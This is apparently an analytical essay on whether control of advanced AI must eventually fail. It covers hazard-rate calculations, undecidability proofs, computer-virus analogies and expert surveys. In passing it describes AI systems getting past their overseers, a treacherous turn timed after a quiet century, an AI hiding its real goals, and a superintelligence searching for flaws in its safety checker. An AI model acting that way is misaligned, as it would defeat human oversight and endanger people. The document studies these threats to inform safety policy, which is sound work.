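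On the other hand, control can last a very long time even if the yearly hazards add up to infinity. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum is infinite, so failure is certain in the end, but control has about a 93% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The chance of failure reaches one half only after roughly 10<sup>30</sup> years, while the universe is about 10<sup>10</sup> years old.

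To show that imperfect control will fail within a period people care about, someone therefore has to explain why the hazard would stay high or fall too slowly, not just point out that some risk always remains.

### Perpetual motion and perpetual safety

Yampolskiy compares lasting AI safety with a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct this argument from his interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break down what the podcast's guests said into premises, including some that the speakers left unstated, and they did not judge whether the arguments were sound. Yampolskiy's premises are roughly these:

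1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
2. Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine.
3. AI systems keep improving and learning, and will eventually modify themselves, while they interact with the world and with malicious people.
4. Existential risks allow no second chance, whereas people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity.
5. Guaranteeing permanent safety means creating the most complex software ever with no bugs, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
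6. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. (The language models inferred this one.)
7. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for systems that modify themselves.
8. A system that modifies itself can always store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about its properties lasts.

He concludes that the control problem is "effectively unsolvable in the long run" and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Much of the argument supports only the second claim. For instance, verification can fall short of certainty even when the hazard is one in a billion.

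The comparison with perpetual motion is also weaker than it looks. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that does work for ever without drawing energy from outside, but nobody has derived a similar law for safety. A watermill can run for centuries because the river supplies energy and the miller replaces worn parts. People could likewise keep inspecting an AI, repairing its safeguards and adding new ones, though these efforts might fall short.

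Lasting control requires only that no bug leads to a catastrophe. That is still difficult, but it is a much lower standard than software without bugs, since most bugs do something minor, such as crashing a program or putting a button in the wrong place.

The hazards compound over the years because there is no second chance after a catastrophe, and later good years can't make up for it. But the lack of a second chance doesn't determine how large the hazard is.

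The premise about systems that keep improving is the strongest support for the claim that control will fail. If every new version brings new ways to go wrong, the hazard may never subside. But this premise is a forecast about AI systems and the people who build them, and no theorem establishes it.

### Machines that drift towards their own needs

In *The Control Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Remmelt (2023) tries to explain why the danger would never go away. The argument, which comes from the systems theorist Forrest Landry, concerns AI that has become self-sufficient, with machines that produce and replace their own parts.

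Perfect copies of hardware are not feasible, so the parts will vary. Some variants will affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply, and those variants will become more common without anyone planning it. But machines need different conditions from people. For example, making computer chips takes extremely high temperatures. Remmelt argues that selection will gradually change the planet to suit the machines until people can no longer live on it, even if the first systems had friendly goals. This process is called *substrate-needs convergence*.

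A friendly AI might try to detect and correct the drift. Remmelt replies that a system can control only the effects it can detect, model and act on, which are a tiny share of all the effects its parts have on the world, while selection works on all of them. In this view, more intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because a more capable system has more parts and more effects to keep track of.

This argument is more ambitious than Yampolskiy's. In a 2025 forum thread, *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Remmelt defines alignment as keeping the probability that an AI does not cause human extinction above "some guaranteeable high floor". That standard allows some risk, so showing that no AI could meet it would rule out more than just perfect safety.

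Mitchell, a commenter on the 2023 post, accepts that the pressure exists but not that it must determine the outcome. Parents can toilet-train a child, and most Hindus in India have never accepted eating cows, although the meat would be useful. An AI might likewise have an instinct against pollution, and a society of AIs might have a culture of leaving the Earth alone. Remmelt replies that children depend on their parents, while a self-sufficient AI would not depend on people, and that cows and humans need nearly the same environment. Almost all the AIs would also have to show restraint, because a small group that didn't could kill everyone.

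Mitchell also suggests engineering a system with so many redundant safeguards that failure would be unlikely "even on geological timescales". If the safeguards are independent, ten that each fail one year in ten would all fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. But one event might disable all ten. If such an event has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the annual hazard is at least 0.1%, and adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness won't bring it below that.

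Remmelt replies, roughly, that redundancy works for aircraft software because conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they have to protect, but that a system that keeps learning and rebuilding itself will start to work in ways its original safeguards do not cover.

That is a good reason to doubt the safeguards, but it doesn't show that they must fail. Comparing how many effects control and selection can each reach doesn't settle the matter either, because control only has to catch the dangerous ones before they become irreversible. Rice farmers can't track every seed that lands in a field, yet they have kept weeds down for thousands of years. Selection did work against them, because hand weeding favoured a type of barnyard grass that looks like rice when it is young. This made weeding harder but didn't end rice farming.

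Remmelt reports that another reader found the claim that evolution will overwhelm control "more asserted than proven". Mitchell concludes that the argument shows at best that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not in principle. Remmelt responds that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is true, but it means the case for restriction doesn't need control to be impossible in principle.

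### Four layers and a few thousand years

Cappelen and colleagues offer a more cautious version of the accumulation argument. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, although they think the same difficulties could arise over shorter periods. They describe four layers of protection: a scientific barrier, a ban, alignment and oversight. Accumulation threatens oversight most directly, because people would have to keep detecting and disabling dangerous systems.

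Their first difficulty is *bottlenecking*, which arises because most safety methods depend at some point on something fallible. A human supervisor may miss a warning, a shutdown switch may not work, and the programmers who write the monitoring code may make mistakes. Such weak points set a floor below which the hazard rate cannot fall. In the earlier example, the hazard started at 1% and dropped by a tenth each year, which gave control a 90% chance of lasting for ever. If the hazard can never go below 0.01%, the chance that control lasts 1,000 years is about 82%, and the chance that it lasts 10,000 years is about 33%.

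Bottlenecks might not matter much over a few decades, but over thousands of years they face the *perfection barrier*, meaning that safety must be close to perfect. For a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, the risk would have to average about one in 28,000 a year. Cappelen and colleagues add that the risk tends to grow as AI systems become more powerful, since old safety methods may not work on new systems.

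Small risks accumulate only if they are not perfectly correlated. If 100 systems each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If all 100 systems share a single flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance is still 1%. Correlation therefore lowers the risk when any one failure would cause a catastrophe, but raises it when a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail together.

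An optimist could answer that more capable AI will also be better at making AI safe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and danger are unlikely to grow at exactly the same rate, a problem they call *equilibrium fluctuation*. From time to time a new ability will appear before anyone knows how to control it. Suppose control has a 5% chance of failing in one year out of every twenty, and no chance of failing in the others. It then has a 77% chance of lasting 100 years but only an 8% chance of lasting 1,000.

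The argument that imperfect control must eventually fail depends on the dangerous years staying equally dangerous. If the risk is 5% in the first dangerous year and halves in each one after that, control has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall like this, because success encourages people to take more risks. As long as AI systems are safe, researchers will try to make them more powerful. Giving up a little control may also bring a large gain in power, which developers may find hard to resist over a long period.

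Cappelen and colleagues conclude that oversight is "an unlikely survival story", and they give it a chance of working when they estimate the overall risk. They don't conclude that control is impossible, though their phrase "powerful in principle barriers" to perfect safety can sound like that claim. They calculate the overall risk for five sample sets of opinions. The last column below, which is not theirs, recalculates it as if oversight were certain to fail.

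| Sample view | Barrier holds | Ban holds | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity destroyed | If oversight must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% | 36% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" (expects a ban) | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% | 53.2% |
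| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% | 72.9% |

If oversight is certain to fail, the moderate optimist's estimate doubles, but the pessimist's rises by only about seven percentage points because the pessimist already expected little from oversight. The estimates still range from 0.1% to about 73% because they also depend on the other three layers. Cappelen and colleagues think bottlenecks and the perfection barrier make alignment harder too. If alignment were also certain to fail, the moderate optimist's estimate would rise to 25%.

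Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should give a higher probability of doom than Cappelen and colleagues' model does. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, thinks the model may overestimate the risk, because its four layers might not cover every way for humanity to survive. For instance, many powerful and misaligned systems might exist without any of them destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues count a stable conflict between such systems as a special case of oversight, even though nobody would be overseeing the systems in the usual sense.

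### When nobody knows the hazard rate

So far, each example has assumed a known hazard. In reality nobody knows what it will be, and this changes the long-run odds.

Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2% a year, and never changes. Its average is 1%, and if it were known to be 1%, control would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 years. But control is sure to last if the hazard is 0 and has about a 13% chance if it is 2%, which gives an average of 57%. The difference is much larger over 1,000 years, when the chance is about 50% if the hazard is uncertain and 0.004% if it is known to be 1%.

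Suppose the yearly risk of failure is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. At 2%, a failure would probably happen within the first 100 years, so if a world goes that long without one, the chance that its risk is 0 should rise from 50% to about 88%. Someone who compounds a best guess of the yearly risk over centuries leaves this out and will be too pessimistic.

Bates reports a related effect in *Dissolving AI Risk*. Allowing for uncertainty in a statistical model of AI risk shifted the distribution of results towards the low end. He stresses that this effect depends on assumptions about the structure of the risk.

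The effect in the example also has limits. The risk in the first year is 1% either way, so uncertainty about the hazard should not reassure anyone worried about the near future. The long-run improvement comes mainly from the possibility that the hazard is zero or close to it. If the hazard were equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the chance of lasting 100 years would be 41%, only slightly better than 37%. And a century without catastrophe is good evidence of a low hazard only if a dangerous AI would probably have revealed itself by then, which an AI waiting for the right moment for a treacherous turn would not have done.

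### What would make the hazard fall or rise

Better methods could reduce the hazard permanently. One of Remmelt's commenters argues that a capable and aligned AI could take over keeping its successors aligned. Most of the danger would then come before the first such AI, and the later hazards might add up to very little. Remmelt objects that nobody has shown the AI could correct its errors well enough for this to work over the long term.

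A halt in capability growth would also help, because engineers could work with the same kind of system year after year and fix its faults as they found them, without new abilities creating more. But a ban that produced this halt would have its own hazard rate. Cappelen and colleagues note that accidents such as the *Hindenburg* fire and Three Mile Island held back whole technologies, but that none of these has influenced technology for a thousand years.

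The hazard would rise if stronger systems outgrew the methods for controlling them, or if the number of developers grew. A single developer with a hazard of 0.1% a year has a 90% chance of going 100 years without a catastrophe. Ten such developers with independent risks have a 37% chance of all doing so. If the number of developers doubled every few years, each would have to halve its annual risk as often to keep the total from rising.

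The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects the hazard to stay manageable. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument from his interview on the podcast, AI will develop gradually and people will find countermeasures, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. He also expects new methods to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate people, he argues, their own AI assistants will be at least as smart as it is and will block its attempts, as spam filters block spam.

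Koçak and colleagues compare this argument with Yampolskiy's and find that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on three basic points: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to risks that allow no recovery. Each disagreement bears on how large the hazard will be or whether it will fall, not on whether a perfect guarantee is possible.

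## Whether impossibility proofs strengthen or weaken the case

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how large the hazard is, and no theorem has settled that question. People who worry about AI could therefore make their case without the impossibility proofs. Whether they should depends on whether the proofs support conclusions that a prediction of failure can't, make no difference, or make the case easier for critics to attack.

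### What the proofs rule out

Suppose a company advertises a program that can examine any AI system and always determine correctly whether that system will harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues showed, by reduction from the halting problem, that no such program can exist, so a regulator could reject the claim without testing the program or looking at its code. The regulator could also reject a developer's promise of complete safety if it relied on approval from such a program.

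The theorem is much less useful against modest claims. A developer might claim only that its checker approves some systems and never approves a harmful one, or that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below one in a million. Either claim could be false, but a regulator would need evidence about the particular system to find out.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy wants to shift the burden of proof. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, republished by the website Daily Philosophy, he writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. He thinks AI safety researchers have skipped this step, and he says nobody has published a proof, or "even a rigorous argument", that the control problem is solvable in principle.

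Researchers often work without knowing whether a problem can be solved, since often the only way to show that it can is to solve it. Mathematicians tried for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s, and none of them knew that a proof existed. The people who settled the five-state busy beaver problem had no guarantee of success either.

The lack of a proof that control is possible is evidence of impossibility only to the extent that such a proof would probably have been found by now if control were possible. Suppose someone is 50% confident that control is impossible in principle, and thinks that if it is possible, there was a 5% chance that somebody would have proved so already. Learning that nobody has should raise their confidence to about 51%. The lack of a proof that control is impossible in principle is equally weak evidence that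 it is possible.

Yampolskiy's argument works better as a rule about who must justify an action. In many countries, a drug company must show that a new drug is acceptably safe before selling it, rather than patients having to show that it is dangerous. Such a rule exists because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a successful release would be good, releasing an AI is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about one in 1,000. A developer without good evidence that the risk is that low shouldn't release the system, even if nobody can show that the risk is higher.

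Placing the burden of proof on AI companies doesn't require control to be impossible. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a 2023 forum post, places it there mainly because alignment looks so difficult. The post adds that alignment might be impossible, but concedes that this is "far from being a consensus view".

The post's author also offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the chance of doom, given AGI, is 10% or less. One commenter called this an "isolated demand for rigor", because no detailed technical argument supports a figure above 10% either. That objection is fair when the question is what to believe, since low and high estimates both need reasons. But it doesn't answer the claim about companies, which concerns who may expose other people to a risk while the estimates are disputed.

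How much developers must prove also matters. They may one day be able to show that the risk is below a stated figure. But the undecidability theorems suggest that they will never be able to give a perfect guarantee covering whatever their AI might turn itself into, so requiring one would amount to a permanent ban. Such a ban may be the right policy, but this defence of it needs Yampolskiy's further premise that even a tiny risk is too large.

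### Remedies for a hard problem and an impossible one

A proof that control is impossible in principle would matter most for deciding what to do.

| | If control is difficult | If control is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of some decades | Gives researchers time to find a method | Postpones the failure |
| Alignment research | May solve the problem | Helps only with less advanced systems |
| A careful developer building it first | May be safer than a reckless one | No safer in the end |
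| When to lift a ban | When the methods are good enough | Never |

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% if people build a superintelligence now and 10% if they build it after thirty years of research. A thirty-year pause would then remove most of the danger. But if no method of control could ever work, research would not lower the chance, and people could avoid the failure only by never building the system. Impossibility would also defeat an argument that appeals to AI companies, that a responsible company should build superintelligence before an irresponsible one does.

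The existing proofs don't establish that control is impossible in this sense, so they don't justify acting as if it were. If control is merely difficult, doing so could lead people to abandon research that would have succeeded. CSER makes this point in its response to Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing that if many popular summaries of the proof were correct, researchers would be "compelled to put away resources" from AI safety and from formal verification, the mathematical checking of software.

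Yampolskiy doesn't consistently recommend abstaining either. In the Daily Philosophy article he writes that misaligned AI is the only possible outcome "without an effective safety program", which suggests an effective one could help.

For now, people who think control is difficult and people who think it is impossible can support the same policy. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and the statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

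That wording doesn't commit anyone to the view that control is impossible, or even that it will probably fail. The phrase "not lifted before" leaves open whether the prohibition will ever end, so someone who expects a solution within twenty years could sign, and so could someone who expects the conditions never to be met. The signatories ask for a consensus among scientists rather than a proof or a perfect guarantee, and scientists could reach that consensus without any of them believing that the risk is zero. The statement doesn't define "controllably", so it doesn't settle how small the chance of failure would have to be. But it does put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, and it doesn't need an impossibility theorem to do so.

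### Why the theorem leaves the odds unchanged

Someone who wants to know how likely control is to fail should ask whether the undecidability theorem is more to be expected if control will fail than if it will hold. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, makes the comparison exact. Suppose a person starts with a 30% credence that control will fail, and then learns some piece of evidence E:

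P(fails, given E) = 0.3 × P(E, given fails) / [0.3 × P(E, given fails) + 0.7 × P(E, given holds)]

A theorem about all possible programs is true whether the systems people actually build turn out to be easy or hard to control. If E is the theorem, both conditional probabilities are therefore 1, and the new credence is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The person should still be 30% confident that control will fail. Someone who started at 5% or 90% should stay there too.

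One exception is that someone may have been counting on a perfect checker, since people don't know every mathematical truth in advance. Suppose a person thought there was a 10% chance that such a checker was possible, and that control had a 3% chance of failing if it was and a 33% chance if it wasn't. Their overall credence in failure was 30%, and learning the theorem should raise it to 33%. But Turing published his result in 1936, and anyone who understood it should have given up on a perfect checker long before Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to superintelligence.

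A different kind of result would change the odds. Suppose researchers found a lower bound on the failure rate of the systems that companies are going to build: whatever the developers did with the available methods, these systems would get past their overseers at least that often. Some of the futures in which control holds would be incompatible with this bound. If it ruled out half of them and none of the futures in which control fails, the credence in failure would rise to

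0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) ≈ 46%

A lower bound of this kind could itself be a theorem. Unlike the undecidability theorem, it would concern how often real systems fail.

A pessimist can reply that a hostile superintelligence might study its checker and search for a program that the checker gets wrong, so an error that is rare among programs picked at random could become likely. This is a good reason to worry about checkers that are only usually right. If a checker answers "cannot tell" whenever it has no proof of safety, the AI would have to find a mistake in the checker's code or in its assumptions about the hardware. The AI's chance of success depends on its abilities and on the quality of the engineering.

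### Computer viruses

Virus writers and the makers of antivirus software have been in this kind of contest for decades, and a similar theorem applies to them. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that infects other programs. He supposes that somebody has a perfect detector, D, and then describes a program that runs D on itself:

- If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus.
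- If D classifies the program as harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus.

The detector D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector exists. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist David Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem. He attaches an infection routine to the end of an arbitrary program, much as Alfonseca and colleagues attach a harmful one.

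Cohen was prepared to accept a virus detector that raised false alarms and missed some viruses, provided that it caught a large number of them. In his example, a simple virus puts the number 1234567 in the first line of every program it infects. A computer can stop it by refusing to run any program that begins with this number. An attacker who knows about the defence can change the number to 123456, and the defender can then look for that. He concluded that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, but no detector can catch every virus.

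*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), a journal version of this work, sounds bleaker. Its abstract refers to "the infeasibility of viral defense in large classes of systems". A reader who saw only that phrase could easily have expected antivirus software to fail.

Evans points out that defenders don't always have to decide whether a program is a virus. They can make a suspicious program write only to temporary copies of files, then destroy the copies. The program then can't infect any lasting file, whether or not it is a virus. This method also prevents legitimate programs from saving work, but a more selective version could allow some changes and block others.

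Imperfect detection can even be enough to wipe out a virus. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), an IBM paper also called *Computer Viruses*, models infections as an epidemic. A virus can spread widely only if infected machines pass it on faster than people find and clean them. If an infected computer infects another every ten weeks on average, and its owner takes nine weeks on average to notice and remove the virus, the virus will eventually die out. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), an earlier IBM study, offers a related explanation of why viruses infected surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses. Its model assumes that after finding one infected machine, people check its neighbours.

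White and colleagues also had six years of data on several hundred thousand PCs, mostly from large companies. Thousands of viruses existed for DOS, then the usual PC operating system, but fewer than 10% had appeared in a real incident. Even the most common ones caused less than one incident per 1,000 PCs in any quarter. White and colleagues concluded that changes in computers and operating systems had the greatest influence on which viruses spread. The Brain virus, for example, spread widely when people started their PCs from floppy disks, and nearly disappeared once PCs had hard disks.

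The National Computer Security Association later surveyed 300 large North American workplaces and estimated that viruses infected about 33 of every 1,000 computers each month, up from about ten a year earlier (NCSA, 1997). Over the same period, the share of PCs with some protection rose from 60% to 73%. The main cause of the increase in infections was a new type of virus that spread through documents, especially Microsoft Word files, and accounted for 80% of the reported infections. These figures aren't directly comparable with IBM's. Antivirus companies helped pay for the survey, and some of the respondents' estimates may be wrong by as much as 50%, according to its report.

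Protection also appears to have reduced infections. Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) compares PCs with and without up-to-date protection. According to SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software*, a later Microsoft report put the infection rate on one group of Windows computers at 0.6% with up-to-date protection and 2.4% with none. Some of the gap may be because people who update their software are also more careful about what they download. Microsoft, which sells the operating system, also had an interest in the result.

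The theorem was true when infections were rare and when they tripled within a year, and it was true for computers with and without protection. Someone forecasting infection rates in 1984 would have learned more by asking how people were going to exchange files than by consulting the theorem.

Viruses are a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. The owner of an infected computer can usually clean it and carry on, whereas a failure to control a superintelligence may be permanent. A superintelligence might also be far better at finding weaknesses than any virus writer. These differences could make control of AI much more likely to fail, and the consequences of failure much worse, but neither comes from undecidability.

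### An argument that proves too much

CSER objects that the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues proves too much. It suggests that similar reasoning could also establish the plainly false conclusion that all programs are unpredictable. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers write much more complicated programs every day and reason successfully about what they will do.

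Defenders can answer that an error in a word processor may destroy an afternoon's work, while an error in a superintelligence may kill everyone. That is a good reason to hold the superintelligence to a higher standard. But then the argument depends on how large and how likely the harm is, and undecidability adds nothing to it.

Optimists can also use the same mathematics. In *Runaway AI not likely*, a message to an internet mailing list, LaForge (2023) uses Rice's theorem and the halting problem to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion. The idea has some appeal, because if no procedure can determine in general what a program will do, an AI that rewrites itself can't determine in general whether the new version will be better or even work.

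LaForge's argument fails for the same reason as the pessimistic one. To improve itself, an AI only needs to find some changes that it can test, as human programmers do. It doesn't need to judge every possible program. But a pessimist who thinks undecidability makes AI uncontrollable has trouble rejecting LaForge's argument, because both assume that what can't be decided for all programs can't be decided for the relevant ones.

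The proofs also invite the reply that no technology is perfectly safe. If an advocate mainly argues that nobody can guarantee control, a critic can agree, mention airliners and dams, and leave the audience thinking the matter is settled, without addressing whether control will probably fail. An advocate can avoid this by starting with the probability of failure. If that estimate is 30%, for example, the critic can't rebut it by pointing out that nothing is perfectly safe.

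### Whether a failed proof damages the other arguments

Logically, refuting an additional argument doesn't weaken the others. If someone's credence in failure was 30% on other grounds and rose to 50% because of a proof that turns out not to support the increase, it should go back to 30%, but no lower.

Confidence in the case may reasonably fall lower for someone who has been relying on the advocate's judgement. The forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* points out that a very bad argument is evidence that the person offering it judges arguments badly, so their best argument may have a hidden flaw too. A reader who can check the other arguments directly has much less reason to infer this.

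It is hard to find a prominent critic who makes the mistake of rejecting the whole case for AI catastrophe because the impossibility proofs fail. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox challenges the way Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem, but he is disputing what one can prove about arbitrary machines, not how dangerous AI will be. One of the clearest rebuttals came from CSER, a centre for the study of existential risk, whose researchers add that complex programs can still have unintended consequences and that these are potentially a great source of risk. Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, also says he is not claiming that control is impossible in principle.

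Ordinary readers might react differently. Psychologists have studied whether weak arguments make strong ones less persuasive, an effect they call *argument dilution*. A weak argument can only help if people add up the arguments they hear, but it can hurt if they average them. Someone who scores one argument at 9 out of 10 and another at 3 might then rate the case 6 overall.

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, found signs of averaging in people's judgements of risk. They ran six experiments with 3,059 people in the United States. In one, half the participants heard a real radio-style advertisement for an antidepressant with its full list of side effects, and the others heard a version that was three seconds shorter and left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full list rated the drug's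 side effects as less severe overall, even though they remembered more of the serious ones.

Across the experiments, the effect was modest, at about 0.29 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who saw only the serious side effects will give a higher severity rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when the serious side effects were in large, bold red type.

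Obermaier and Koch ran four experiments for *The paradox of argument strength* (2024). Participants read either one strong argument for a proposal or the same argument with several weaker ones, then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

| Proposal | Strong argument alone | Strong argument with weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Building a new railway route | 3.75 | 3.47 |
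| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Having a yearly health check | 3.56 | 3.11 |

In the cultural centre experiment the extra arguments helped, and Obermaier and Koch suspected that readers hadn't found them very weak. They tested this in the health check experiment by giving a third group the strong argument with three moderately strong ones, such as savings for the health system, and support rose to 4.07. The clearly weak arguments, such as a free video about cholesterol, lowered support. Each group had only 36 to 62 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

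Other findings suggest the opposite. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which students read an editorial about a campus policy. When the policy mattered little to them, nine arguments persuaded them more than three did, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Weak arguments may also motivate people who already agree. *How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) reports research by Omair Akhtar and colleagues in which weak arguments for a cause made its supporters more willing to act than strong ones did.

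An exaggerated warning about viruses had a similar effect on a much larger scale. In early 1992, news reports predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy the data on hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers on 6 March. White and colleagues estimate that it damaged about as many machines that day as ordinary hardware faults did. But the scare led many people to buy antivirus software, which detected many other viruses. Fewer incidents were reported over the next few months. White and colleagues still thought the panic had wasted a lot of time and money.

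The experiments closest to AI risk are in *When Less is More*, a preprint on dilution that includes arguments about AI regulation. In the first study, adding a weak argument seemed to make the case less persuasive, but a second study did not reproduce this. A third found a loss of persuasiveness when the weak argument went against people's initial position.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an impossibility proof makes the case for AI catastrophe more or less persuasive. Existing studies may be a poor guide because the weak arguments they used looked weak from the start. Many readers will find a mathematical proof impressive until somebody explains what it leaves out, and the studies didn't measure how people treat the remaining arguments after an impressive one has failed.

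## What evidence there is that control will probably fail

Anyone who bases the case for AI catastrophe on the probability that control will fail needs evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. The available evidence consists of expert opinion, failures and successes of control in existing systems, and arguments about how far those results apply to much more capable ones. It is good evidence that control has a serious chance of failing, but much weaker evidence that failure is more likely than not.

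### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes the question's wording from the previous round.

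The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered, and either worried researchers or sceptics may have been keener to take part.

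The median doubled in a year, from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but a small change in opinion could have caused this. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them choose 10% or more. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was asked. In the latest round, the share was 51% across three versions of the question.

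The question is about catastrophe and doesn't mention control, so getting from one to the other takes some arithmetic. Take a respondent who answers 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build very capable AI, and thinks half of all control failures would be existential catastrophes. If every catastrophe came through a control failure, this respondent's chance that control fails would be

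0.10 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 25%

For the implied chance of control failure to reach 50%, the respondent would have to think that only a quarter of control failures would be existential catastrophes. The wording also covers catastrophes without a control failure, such as a deliberate attack using AI, which lowers the implied figure further. The typical answer therefore fits "a serious chance of failure" better than "probable failure". But 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, and on the same assumptions an answer of 25% implies about a 63% chance that control fails, so a sizeable minority may well think failure is probable.

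It's unclear how good these forecasters are. Survey respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers aren't sure of the reason either. Researchers whose forecasts vary this much with the question probably don't have a precise view of a much stranger risk.

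Some individual estimates are higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they cover different periods and are based on different assumptions about what governments will do.

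Others avoid figures or distrust them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

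Many experts settle on roughly 10%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read polls of experts and one another's essays. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers also came out at about 10%. Kauk doesn't treat these answers as independent judgements, because the models probably repeat what is in their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

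Higher figures in other surveys often refer to much smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, is 70%. A single bad accident could meet that standard without any lasting loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. "Catastrophic" here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the risks include environmental harm and unemployment.

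### A precise figure from rough guesses

Safety engineers often estimate the risk of an industrial accident by listing the events that could start it and the barriers that would have to fail. A preprint posted in June 2026 applies this method to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. The estimated probability is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%, which is very narrow given how widely experts disagree on the question.

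The model contains six threats, such as an AI that hides its real goals, and two or three preventive barriers against each. If a threat has a 20% chance of arising and each of three barriers has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of losing control by that route is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

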